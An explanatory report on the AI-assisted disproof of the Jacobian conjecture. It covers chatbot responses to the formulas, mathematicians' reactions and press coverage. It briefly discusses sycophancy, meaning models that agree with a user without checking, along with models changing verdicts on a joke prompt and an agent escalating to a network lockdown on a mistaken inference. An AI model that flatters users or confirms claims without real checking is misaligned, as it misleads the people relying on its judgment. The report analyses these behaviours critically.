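| The counterexample is valid | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, Muse Spark 1.1, Seed 2.0 Lite |
| It is not valid, because the determinant is not constant | GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mercury 2, North Mini Code, Laguna XS 2.1 |
| More information needed | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| No answer within the length limit | MiniMax M3 |

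The five rejections were wrong. The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the hand calculation shows and as Ramos and colleagues proved in Isabelle. Woolf wrote that he did not know enough mathematics to find the flaw in the models' arguments, but one quick test is to set x = 1 and y = −1, which makes the factor 1 + xy zero and removes most of the terms. The rows of the table of derivatives become (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (8 − 3z, −3, −1), and the determinant is −2 for every z. Any formula for the determinant that gives another value there is wrong.

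Claude Opus 4.8 treated the counterexample as one that already existed and asked for details before giving a verdict. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the most enthusiastic response, urging the user to write up the discovery at once. Qwen3.7 Max called the calculations flawless but made its verdict conditional on the map not being the result of a typo.

Woolf had expected more disbelief from the models, but even in their reasoning traces he found little doubt that an unknown person could have made such a discovery. So he sent the same 14 models a second message, which said that a cat had produced the formulas by jumping on the keyboard.

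He reported that the chatbots reached similar conclusions but made more jokes. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended checking carefully for a transcription error and added that the cat should be first author if the formula held up. Nemotron replied that the cat had "lied about the Jacobian determinant" and called the map cubic, though its degree is 7. MiniMax M3 answered this time but did not mention the conjecture. It correctly described the map as locally reversible everywhere, but also said that several sheets come together at special points, which is impossible for a locally reversible map.

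In the excerpts Woolf published, at least two models seem to have changed their verdicts. Mercury 2 rejected the counterexample in reply to the first message, but called the cat's version "perfectly consistent". GLM 5.2's reasoning about the cat moved from doubt towards accepting that the determinant was −2. With only one published answer per model for each message, nobody can tell whether the cat caused the changes or answers to the same message vary between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence for ranking the models.

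Woolf's test also had no false counterexample for comparison. A model that tends to agree with its user would have confirmed Alpöge's map without checking it properly, and Woolf could have caught this by sending a second map with one coefficient changed. Hacker News users raised the same worry about flattery, saying that praise from a chatbot that praises every idea doesn't help people recognize a good one.

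Woolf's message supplied the formulas, the determinant and the three points, so the models only had to confirm them. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that a model could have found the map, which requires searching a vast number of polynomials without knowing whether a solution exists. An OpenAI researcher reported that an internal system had found essentially the same map, but a Hacker News user pointed to six failed attempts to get a disproof from the public GPT-5.6 Pro, even with hints.

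### Why the replies were doubtful

The doubt most likely came from the training data. Textbooks, papers and websites all described the conjecture as open, and many also warned about the false proofs it had attracted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to the cat message included a similar warning about earlier false counterexamples and the mistakes behind them, such as a determinant that is zero at some overlooked complex point.

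Some caution is reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 10,000 messages claiming to refute a famous conjecture is right, and a model's check passes every correct claim but also mistakenly passes one false claim in 1,000. Among 10,000 messages, the check passes the one correct claim and about ten false ones, so a claim that passes is only about 9 percent likely to be right. Passing a second, equally reliable check whose errors are independent of the first's raises that to about 99 percent.

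It made sense for ChatGPT to check again by another method, but less sense to continue to a seventh check, especially since algebra software makes far fewer than one error in 1,000 on a calculation like this. Repeating a calculation with the same program adds little, because the same fault could affect every run.

The same reasoning does not explain the wrong determinants. A low starting probability is a reason to doubt a result, but it does not change the value of a determinant. Some of the models may be poor at long algebra. In others, the expectation that the claim was false may have caused the error. It would help to give the models the same calculation as an exercise, with no mention of a conjecture, and see whether they still get it wrong.

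A couple of days after Alpöge's post, John D. Cook, a mathematician who blogs about applied mathematics, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before a counterexample was found. As he recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Claude answered that no counterexample existed and offered to look at a source if he had one. It also said that mathematicians had been divided over the conjecture. Cook had not included the formulas, so Claude had nothing to calculate and answered from its training data alone. The reply was out of date but sensible given that data.

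### Claude on "fable", and the question of feelings

Cook found it unsurprising that Claude did not know about its own discovery. He added that Claude had not made the discovery anyway, since it was "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician", like a piece of chalk. His first point holds whoever deserves the credit, because a language model does not normally learn from its conversations as they happen. Work done in Alpöge's session would not appear in anyone else's unless a user pasted it in or the model found it online.

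Fable 5 gave much the same explanation to a user named Guy Tamam, who had shown it the proof. According to The Next Web, it replied that the "fable" in the credit was in a sense itself, since it was the same model family, but in another conversation on another computer, and that it had no memory of that conversation. The site called this perhaps the eeriest footnote to the story. The description is accurate, but Fable needed only the credit in the post and ordinary facts about how chatbots work to write it.

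Other replies sounded more emotional. Hacker News users described models going into "psychosis" over the formulas. One user reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made repeated excuses and kept mentioning its "discomfort" and "flinching" as he changed its mind. The programmer Victor Taelin posted screenshots of replies, which started an argument about whether people would take such text as a sign of consciousness.

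Some users took the reactions seriously. One argued that a model with knowledge encoded in it can experience cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs. He compared the replies to the behavior of a friend's AI agent. The friend had sent messages from the agent's old account and then asked the agent about them. The agent had no record of sending them, concluded there had been a security breach, and called for locking down the whole network. Another user dismissed the expressions of surprise as mimicry.

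In both the agent's behavior and the chatbots' rechecking, a model's output observably changed because strong new evidence conflicted with its information. But language models learn from human writing, in which people who get an astonishing result often say that they must have made a mistake. A model could produce the same words with or without any feeling behind them, so the screenshots cannot show whether the chatbots felt anything.

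### When the problem itself is famous

A problem's reputation for difficulty can also affect a model's own attempts to solve it. One Hacker News user tested this by giving a model the Collatz conjecture in disguise. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The user wrote that the model was finding interesting things until it recognized the problem, and then produced only reasons why nothing would work.

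Something similar happened when Anthropic tried Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero. Scientific American reported that researchers told the model to "take a real stab" at it, but it quickly gave up and turned to a related question. It made progress on that question but at first doubted its own result. Anthropic suggested that Claude may have learned from its training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. The researchers used encouraging prompts to counter this, as in the work on the Jacobian conjecture.

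Models sometimes overestimate their chances of solving open problems. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. It was told to pick problems it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving, which excluded the famous ones. When it tried them, 75 stayed open, far more than its estimates implied. Eight of the 100 had been solved before the test began, and the model had wrongly listed five of those as open.

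In July, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and asked whether the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample too. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture is about averages of polynomials in random variables, and mathematicians had already shown that it implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false as well. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the model produced a counterexample in four variables with no further human help.

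The prompt encouraged the model and also included the news about the Jacobian conjecture, which guaranteed that a counterexample existed in some number of variables. The user did not report trying the same request without the news, so we don't know how much the news helped. After being shown the four-variable example, Claude Fable 5 found one in three variables.

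## What mathematicians said about its importance

Anyone with the formulas could soon confirm that the conjecture was false, but mathematicians argued about how much the result mattered, both as mathematics and as a sign of what AI could do. Several gave their views within two days. Later that week, nearly 3,000 mathematicians met in Philadelphia for the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest gathering, held every four years.

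### First reactions

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called the result "a pretty big deal" in remarks to New Scientist quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. He thought it was probably the biggest conjecture so far in which AI had played a significant role. According to The Next Web, Timothy Gowers said it was the first problem solved by AI outside his own field that he already knew about. He called this amazing but said it was not the end of mathematics, because a counterexample is not a grand theory.

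Both remarks are mostly about how famous the problem is, and a famous problem can have a shallow solution. Gowers praised OpenAI's unit distance result in May for the quality of its argument, but Alpöge's post contained no argument.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result incredible and posted at 2 a.m. that he could not stop laughing. The blogger at Quantum Calculus, who had learned of the conjecture from the mathematician Jürgen Moser, expected machines to solve other highly ranked problems.

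Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that it was "a big day" and a great time to be alive. He saw the result as a sign that language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" that the AI researcher Christian Szegedy had predicted about five years earlier. But he said that in a delicate 150-page proof with hundreds of steps, models still tended to cover the gaps with plausible filler, since they had no reputation to lose. He also called them "abysmal" at asking questions, and did not think it was a coincidence that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's Jacobian conjecture are named after the people who posed them.

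Buzzard's blog post of 20 July, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, treats the Jacobian result as the latest in a run of counterexamples. The one he had checked in Lean on 11 July concerned group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, and OpenAI's model Sol found one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard found this more interesting than the unit distance result, though far easier. He considered suggesting a press release, but by then he was "almost becoming immune" to such news.

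Someone called Akhil, presumably Akhil Mathew, sent Buzzard that counterexample. Buzzard remarked to him that machines were getting good at finding counterexamples, and suggested they try the Hodge conjecture next. Eight days later, Alpöge thanked his friend Akhil for asking about the Jacobian conjecture.

At lunch on 14 July, a colleague of Buzzard's at Imperial College argued that if a machine could find the Grothendieck counterexample so easily, people had not thought enough about the question, so it was not very interesting. Buzzard, who had once spent a week working hard on it, said the colleague was in the denial stage of grief. That argument would be harder to make about the Jacobian conjecture, which van den Essen had worked on since 1985. Still, much of the best-known effort had gone into trying to prove the conjecture and into the two-variable case. Fewer people may have been looking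 for a three-variable counterexample than one would expect from the problem's age.

### Mathew and Blumberg

Mathew was less excited than Buzzard. He told Roytburg that current AI models give the "how" without the "why". Anyone could check that the counterexample was correct, he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." He called the pace of events "very rapid and very unsettling", especially for junior mathematicians.

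Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who is part of a project that tests AI on research mathematics, was the best-known skeptic. He told Mashable that the result had not changed his view of what AI can and can't do, because it was exactly the kind of thing he expected. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that he considered it a significant achievement for AI but thought that, as mathematics, it "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines.

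He explained the second point by asking whether anyone would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet saying only that cancer can be cured. He said people want to learn something from the answer. According to Blumberg, Smale had put the conjecture on his list because he thought solving it would help mathematicians understand more about how nature is structured.

### Could a machine just check all the polynomials?

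A computer algebra system can check a map like Alpöge's almost instantly. The difficulty is the number of maps.

Tao compared the 1,329 coefficients that must be zero in the determinant with the 120 free ones in a single polynomial of degree 7, and concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such an example. The three polynomials together have 360 free coefficients. If a computer tried only whole numbers from −12 to 12, the smallest symmetric range that includes all the coefficients of Alpöge's map when expanded, it would have 25³⁶⁰ maps to check. That number has 504 digits, so no computer could check a noticeable fraction of the maps.

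The search becomes far smaller if it assumes the map's symmetry, in which x has weight −1, y weight 1 and z weight 2. The three outputs can then contain only terms of weight 2, 1 and −1 respectively. If the search also assumes the right degrees (7, 6 and 4) and allows no power of z above the first, these terms remain:

- First output: z, xyz, x²y²z, x³y³z, y², xy³ and x²y⁴
- Second output: y, xy², x²y³, xz, x²yz and x³y²z
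- Third output: x, x²y and x³z

There are now 16 coefficients to choose, and Alpöge's map uses all 16 terms. The number of conditions also falls, from 1,329 to at most 18. With the same range of values, about 2 × 10²² maps are left.

That is still a lot, but the computer doesn't have to try them one by one. A determinant is linear in each of its rows, so once the second and third outputs are fixed, the conditions on the first are linear equations in seven unknowns, which a computer can solve very quickly. It only has to run through the nine coefficients of the other two outputs, about 3.8 trillion combinations. That would be a big job, but feasible. The computer would also have to test the maps it found for colliding points, since many maps with a constant determinant have inverses.

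Blumberg was right that a machine could find this map by searching, provided that someone or something first chose a suitable family of maps. The choices in the calculation above are obvious only in hindsight. A real search would have had to try other weights and degrees, with no guarantee that any would work. Machines could have done such a search long before Fable, yet nobody had found the map, which suggests that the hard part was choosing the family.

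Melissa Lee, the Monash University mathematician who wrote the Monash Lens article, also said the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous space of possible maps. She concluded that AI might be as valuable for discovering unexpected mathematical objects as for constructing proofs. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki said that searching for a counterexample like this takes real insight, The Next Web reported. People later disputed whether that insight came from Alpöge or from Fable.

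After the post, Antonov ran his own searches, first with FindInstance, a Wolfram Language command that looks for a solution to a set of conditions, and then with a more extensive parallel brute-force search. Because he already had the counterexample, his searches are weak evidence about how hard it would have been to find.

### Is a counterexample worth less than a proof?

Blumberg told Mashable that finding one counterexample was not nearly as big a deal as proving the conjecture would have been, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, so no proof was possible there.

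Blumberg also made a more sensible comparison, between one disproof and another. He contrasted Alpöge's map with OpenAI's unit distance result, which mathematicians could unpack and build on. That result was also a counterexample, but it came with an argument that brought algebraic number theory into a geometry problem. His complaint was therefore more about the missing explanation than about counterexamples in general.

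Within days, Tao and others published explanations of why the map works, so it was no longer fair to say that mathematicians could learn "essentially nothing" from it. Blumberg could reply that the machine had supplied only the formula, which people then worked to understand.

In his 13 August essay *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Kyoto University mathematician Collas (2026) compared disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, which does not tell anyone where to look next. He considered the search for counterexamples the part of mathematics best suited to machines and the least representative of a mathematician's work. He thought no system could yet do the other half of the work, deciding which definitions are worth making. But he wrote that a counterexample is worth "the horizon it opens", and noted that mathematicians had quickly moved on to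 asking what this one revealed about the conjecture.

The disproof was useful because it ruled out some lines of research. Mathematicians can stop trying to prove the conjecture in all dimensions through Drużkowski's maps, and stop trying to prove other conjectures that would imply it. The two-variable case remains open, but researchers working on it now have a new reason to doubt that the conjecture is true there.

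In late August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) called the Jacobian result the most notable AI counterexample to a statement that people had been trying to prove. The article said the model had presumably combined learned intuition with extensive computer search. It called that summer's AI results "relatively low-hanging fruit" because none had required an extensive new theory, but it considered choosing the right direction a form of creativity.

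The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a way to test the point about theory. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes his "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover gets only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture and has to decide whether it is true, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of modern geometry, and a machine would have to find some substitute for that geometry to pass. The Jacobian counterexample can be written down with school algebra, so it is no evidence of whether a machine could do this.

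### At the Philadelphia congress

The congress opened on 23 July, four days after Alpöge's post. At a press conference that day, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematics to join OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Some of his colleagues believed AI would never be good at building theories. Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about mathematics in general, and then about research mathematics.

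Yu Deng, another of the new Fields medalists, was more hopeful. He expected mathematicians to come up with theories and ideas while AI handled the technical details, a category he expected to grow as AI improved. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed agreed with him. Several already used AI to find methods in unfamiliar fields. One, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, had used ChatGPT to construct an example with special properties he needed, and said it would have been very hard to find even with a computer program. This was similar to what happened with the Jacobian conjecture, but on a smaller scale, and his example was one step in a larger project.

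Tao gave the main public lecture on 24 July. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the essay based on it, Tao assumes that AI will become capable of research mathematics and asks what mathematicians want from their research. People had rarely needed to answer this, because solving a hard problem usually also helped them understand the subject and brought them together. AI can separate these goals. In the lecture, Tao warned that mathematicians were very close to a point where a computer might verify a major result that no human could understand or explain.

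He suggested giving more credit for checking solutions, explaining them clearly and absorbing them into the shared body of mathematics. He called the last step "canonisation", meaning that a result becomes part of what the next generation learns (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). He thought this step was the most valuable part of the process and the hardest for AI tools to optimize.

Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, brought up the Jacobian counterexample at an evening reception. He thought Fable had given mathematicians something enjoyable to do rather than doing their job for them, since several leading mathematicians had worked out together on a blog why the conjecture was false. "It's only a happy story," he told Scientific American for its article *The summer AI ate math*, adding that someone in the room was probably explaining it to someone else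 at that moment.

Vakil's account answers Mathew's complaint about the missing story fairly well, but it depends on the counterexample being short. The counterexample is three polynomials with a strong symmetry, so it is easy to analyze. A thousand-page machine-written proof might not give anyone the same pleasure.

Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who has written papers with AI companies, had mixed feelings. Williamson (2026) called recent progress "both surprising and confronting" in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes for his public lecture. When he began preparing the lecture in early May, he thought he would need several slides to convince mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful. When Scientific American's reporter asked whether he would press an imaginary button to make AI go away, he said he would, because "it's all happening too fast."

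### Careers and subscriptions

When Mathew expressed concern for junior mathematicians, funding and doctoral admissions were already falling. Roytburg reported that federal funding for mathematics research had dropped by about 72 percent under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation, and that doctoral admissions at top research universities were down 15 percent that fall. George Washington University planned to admit no funded doctoral students in mathematics. Vakil feared that the story of AI "eating" mathematics would become an excuse for more cuts, though the existing ones were not a response to the counterexample. Two people at the congress pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study while arguing for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions.

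Williamson doubted that the number of teaching jobs would drop much, since smartphones and Google had not made mathematics teaching worthless. But AI threatens the research that those jobs support and the training that leads to it. Supervisors often give students manageable open problems to practice on, and AI is now good at many of these.

The Scientific American reporter also asked doctoral students about the imaginary button, and they split roughly in half. All of them expected AI to keep improving. One student, Hami Mehrabi, said it would make becoming a mathematician harder. Another, Denisse Escobar Parra, agreed that there would be fewer jobs but didn't think it was bad for AI to speed up the work: "I just want to know the truth."

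Baez, who had helped spread word on 20 July that the counterexample was correct, worried about what a career in mathematics would become. He said Buzzard thinks any doctoral student who isn't paying $200 a month for an AI subscription is "crazy". Baez asked whether mathematicians wanted to pay a lot of money for help proving theorems and formalizing them in Lean. He found the prospect dull. He didn't dispute that the models were good, and passed on an expert's admiration for Fable's answers to hard questions in topology.

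One student told Scientific American that he paid for Anthropic's Max plan just to keep up, and that students without a subscription were hurting themselves. Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw a "class divide" between excited people at the top and worried people with less job security. She says on her website that she does not use AI, partly to show graduate students that this is acceptable.

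Max Weinreich went further in an essay posted on 3 August, arguing that mathematicians should refuse to use AI and oppose its development. On 9 August Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that mathematicians had a moral duty not to collaborate with AI companies.

Litt took a middle position. In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. A mathematician there would be thrilled and get straight to work, he wrote, because reading a proof is only the start of understanding it. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of August that he also believed mathematicians urgently needed to adapt.

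### How the verdicts aged

Saha had called the Jacobian conjecture the biggest "so far", and larger results soon followed. On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model had solved ten major open problems. Scientific American reported that on 8 September, at most about seven weeks after Saha's remark, mathematicians used a combination of Anthropic and OpenAI models to solve a Millennium Prize problem, the first solved in 20 years.

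In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem and number 1 on Smale's list. The hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros of a function, so checking them one at a time could refute it but never prove it. The proof therefore ended any hope that AI would be limited to problems where a machine can test candidates until one works.

That affects some July judgments more than others. Buzzard's doubts about long, delicate proofs were explicitly about the models of the time. Gowers's remark was about a first, which later results cannot change. Blumberg's low opinion of the counterexample as mathematics doesn't depend on what AI did afterward, but the contrast between counterexamples and proofs no longer marks a limit on AI. Schneier on Security had predicted that AI would develop truly new mathematics "sooner rather than later", which it said might mean months or decades.

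Some mathematicians changed their minds about AI over the same period. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he was saying that frontier models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

Mathematicians still did not agree that AI was good for their subject, even as its results improved. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students dated 9 September, argued that AI could assert new truths while adding almost nothing to people's collective understanding. The following week, 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

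The worry that nobody would understand the results also grew as the problems got bigger. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR on 26 November, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether anyone would ever understand the new proof of a century-old hypothesis. Mathew had raised a similar concern in July about three short polynomials, and in that case Tao had published an explanation two days after the post.

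## How the English-language press reported it

The main English-language articles of July 2026 drew on interviews with four mathematicians. Abhishek Saha spoke to New Scientist, Kevin Buzzard and Akhil Mathew spoke to Fortune, and Andrew Blumberg spoke to Mashable. A fifth, Melissa Lee, wrote about the result for The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. Most other outlets combined these pieces with posts from X.

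### 20 and 21 July

New Scientist published a report by Matthew Sparkes on 20 July, the day after the post. Sparkes led with the casual tone of the announcement. In the long extract that Human Progress reprinted, he wrote that a mathematician had solved an 87-year-old problem with the help of AI and announced it "unceremoniously in a tweet". He described the conjecture as the idea that a certain type of function "would also work in reverse", and did not mention the determinant. At the end of the extract, he called how Alpöge had done it "the big question". The extract does not mention the World Cup, which most later articles mentioned in their opening lines.

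Newsletters covered the story just as quickly. mtslive's *7/20*, which accompanies a live talk show on X and YouTube, led its news summary with it that day and called Alpöge an Anthropic researcher.

The first headlines about unhappy mathematicians came on 21 July. The popular science site IFLScience ended its headline with "Not Everyone Is Happy About That", and the cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin wrote that the result was shaking the mathematics community. Both headlines appear in PULSE's *A mathematician used Fable 5 to disprove a major math problem* (2026), a brief that the news-tracking site wrote from three headlines alone. According to the brief, what happened next would depend on verification by independent mathematicians and peer-reviewed journals. PULSE last updated the brief nine days after those articles, long after mathematicians had checked the formulas.

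Roytburg's article for Fortune, published at midday on 21 July, had the most original reporting. She opened with the World Cup before turning to the threat to mathematicians, which was also the subject of her headline. To illustrate what a mathematician adds to calculation, Buzzard told her that he knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 cannot be four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Roytburg also cited a June essay by Michael Harris of Columbia University, who argued that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless. For the opposite view, she cited a post in which Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, welcomed the return of the "gentleman scientist" who pays for his own research.

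Roytburg herself wrote that AI was reaching "places where the human mind can't follow". That worry is reasonable for very long machine-written proofs, but not for a counterexample consisting of three short polynomials.

### Later in July

Mashable's Timothy Beck Werth wrote that the conjecture had "proved no obstacle" for Anthropic's newest model, a line The Week quotes. But he also interviewed Blumberg, the best-known skeptic, who thought mathematicians learned very little from the result.

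The Next Web published its article the same week. The headline mentioned the World Cup, and the line beneath it called the result's importance "the more interesting question". The first half collects excited reactions, mostly from X. In one, Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, recalled the wrong proofs the conjecture had attracted and its part in Yitang Zhang's troubled doctorate. The second half relies on Blumberg's interview with Mashable and largely supports his view. Unlike most other outlets, The Next Web also reported that Fable 5 was the public version of a system called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had once described as too capable to release.

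Lee's article also came out that week, and Monash Lens, her university's magazine, republished it under a Creative Commons license. She too began with the World Cup, but only to say that mathematicians were excited about something else. As a mathematician, she could explain the result without interviewing anyone. Most of her article explained what the conjecture says and why it had been hard to refute. She also noted that no outsiders had seen Alpöge's prompts or the model's output.

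By 27 July Smithsonian Magazine had published a longer account, which opened with the 60 million people in the United States who had watched the final. It credits quotations to New Scientist, Mashable, Fortune and The Conversation, and one about OpenAI's May result to The Wall Street Journal, but mentions no interviews of its own. Theara Coleman's article in The Week on 29 July doesn't mention any either. It is a digest of the same outlets except The Wall Street Journal, which is how The Week usually works, and it names the source at almost every step.

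IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, an undated article on its website, was more reassuring. Its experts were three IBM employees on the company's podcast, none of whom was introduced as a mathematician. Olivia Buzek said the model had simply "tried more things" than people had. Ambhi Ganesan credited the success to someone who could steer the model well. Alpöge's post did not describe how he had used Fable, and the article cites no other account, so both were guessing. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, the third panelist, said the pressure would fall on mathematicians who refused to use AI tools. The page ends with links to the AI products and services that IBM sells.

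The articles gave different ages for the problem. IFLScience rounded it down to 80 years, The Week wrote "almost 90", and Fortune's headline called it "century-old", although the article gave 87 years. Lee and Smithsonian Magazine also mentioned Kraus's 1884 version.

Several large outlets paid less attention. Scientific American had covered OpenAI's cycle double cover proof earlier in July, but it seems not to have published a separate news report on the Jacobian conjecture, which it mentioned in a later article about the Philadelphia congress. Yates explained the result on BBC radio's *Inside Science*. Searches found no report on it from that July in The New York Times, The Guardian or Quanta, a magazine known for its coverage of mathematics.

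By the first morning, reporters covering the Jacobian counterexample could write that it was correct. Another of Alpöge's results was harder to report. On 23 August he announced on X that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to label its points locally with triples of complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947. The announcement came with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, which Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Quanta covered the result in an early item of the weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI that it started after the summer. Kakaes spoke to several experts and reported in *Transformation* that early signs favored the proof but that agreement would take time.

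### Two explanations of the determinant

A reporter explaining the counterexample had to convey the step Tao described, from a map being reversible near each point to the same map being reversible as a whole.

Roytburg introduced the subject well, as a question about when you can work out the input from the outputs. But then she wrote that Alpöge's result "met the Jacobian determinant at every point in space", stayed at −2, sent three points to one destination and so "didn't pass the test". The numbers are right, but a determinant is a number calculated from a map, so a map can't meet it. Alpöge's map meets the conjecture's condition that the determinant be a non-zero constant. If that condition is the test, the map passed it and, by sending three points to one destination, disproved the conjecture. Roytburg also did not say what the determinant measures, so readers couldn't tell why −2 everywhere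 should matter.

In the article republished by Monash Lens, Lee asked readers to imagine a function that moves the points of a space around. If its determinant is always the same non-zero number, she wrote, it "never folds or crushes space around a particular point". She explained separately that a function cannot be reversed if it moves two points onto one, because nobody can tell afterwards which was which.

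Lee's explanation is more accurate. Her phrase "around a particular point" covers the local half of the conjecture, and the merging of points is the global half. She doesn't explain how a function can merge points without folding anything, as a bandage does when wound several times around an arm. The bandage has no creases, and any small patch of it lies flat on its own bit of the arm, but places far apart on the bandage cover the same skin.

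Smithsonian Magazine introduced an error when it adapted Lee's account. It correctly quotes her sentence about folding and crushing, but then describes a counterexample as a function that "makes all the points merge". A counterexample needs to merge only two points, and a function that sent every point to the same place would have a determinant of zero, so it could not be a counterexample.

The Week quoted Lee's definition of a conjecture as an idea that some mathematicians believe to be true. Smithsonian Magazine gave nearly the same definition in its own words, but without "some". The omission matters because several specialists had doubted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.

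### How quotations and details traveled

Saha told New Scientist that this was "probably" the biggest conjecture so far in which AI had played a significant role. Sparkes went further in the article's second sentence, writing that experts called the problem the most difficult one AI had yet solved, though Saha is the only expert named in the extract on Human Progress. A big conjecture is a famous or important one, not necessarily the hardest. The Next Web then left out the reference to experts and reported that New Scientist itself called the problem the hardest. Smithsonian Magazine printed Saha's full remark in its article but omitted "probably" from the headline, which has "Biggest Conjecture".

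His remark had been published in China by 23 July. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026) gave Saha's name and university but did not mention New Scientist alongside the quotation. In the Chinese version, he says that this is probably the conjecture in which AI has been most involved, which differs from his original claim.

Three outlets chose different parts of Blumberg's interview with Mashable. The Next Web used his remark that the result had not made him "update my priors" and described him as "pointedly unmoved". Smithsonian Magazine used his comparison with Moses and the stone tablets. Of the three, only The Week included his view that the counterexample was still a significant achievement for AI, so he comes across as less dismissive there. All three also repeated his line about there being a lot of polynomials.

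Mathew's words changed less. Roytburg quoted him describing a "very rapid and very unsettling change", and Smithsonian Magazine repeated this almost word for word. Mathew also complained to Fortune that current AI models in general give the "how" without the "why". Smithsonian Magazine put this complaint at the end of its article, where it reads more like a comment on the counterexample. Both articles identified Mathew as the friend who had brought up the problem, so readers could see that he was not an outside judge.

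The press distorted one of Buzzard's views the most. He had told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Smithsonian Magazine left out Buzzard's name and the length of the proof, and turned his view into a report by Roytburg that models could not give reliable step-by-step instructions for solving conjectures. This broader claim was also out of date, since OpenAI's model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture earlier that month.

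The World Cup detail changed as outlets repeated it. In the post, Alpöge thanked Fable for working during the final. Roytburg wrote that the model had resolved the problem during the match, and The Next Web reported that Alpöge posted during it. IBM's later article said he was watching the game while he used the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *the month ai conquered math*, a later newsletter, described July as a month in which one tweet after another announced that an old conjecture had been settled, and it also mentioned the final.

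Lee's article was the exception, because other sites could reprint it in full. Monash Lens doesn't allow them to edit or shorten the text and requires them to name the author. Readers of a reprint therefore got her full explanation and her caution about the unpublished prompts.

### The mathematician, the model and the company

Many headlines credited AI or Fable with solving the problem. The blog post *the tool is not the author* complained that the coverage had focused on the language model, and listed Alpöge's qualifications in response, including his thesis prize at Harvard and his doctorate at Princeton. By contrast, another blogger, whose post was reposted on bubbles.town, read New Scientist's description and wished he had thought of running the problem through a prompt himself. He compared the result to winning the lottery.

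The articles also differed in how clearly they told readers that Alpöge works for the company that makes Fable.

| Article | Description of Alpöge | Maker of the model |
|---|---|---|
| New Scientist, in the extract on Human Progress | At Harvard University | Not given |
| Roytburg in Fortune | Anthropic employee | Not given |
| The Next Web | Harvard fellow who "lists an Anthropic affiliation" | Anthropic |
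| Monash Lens | Mathematician working at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Smithsonian Magazine | Of Anthropic and Harvard | Anthropic |
| The Week | Harvard mathematician and Anthropic employee | Anthropic |
| IBM | An unnamed Anthropic employee | Anthropic |

Roytburg's article called Alpöge an Anthropic employee but never named Fable or said who had made it, so readers could not see the connection. Smithsonian Magazine made the connection clear by identifying both Alpöge's employer and Fable's maker in one sentence.

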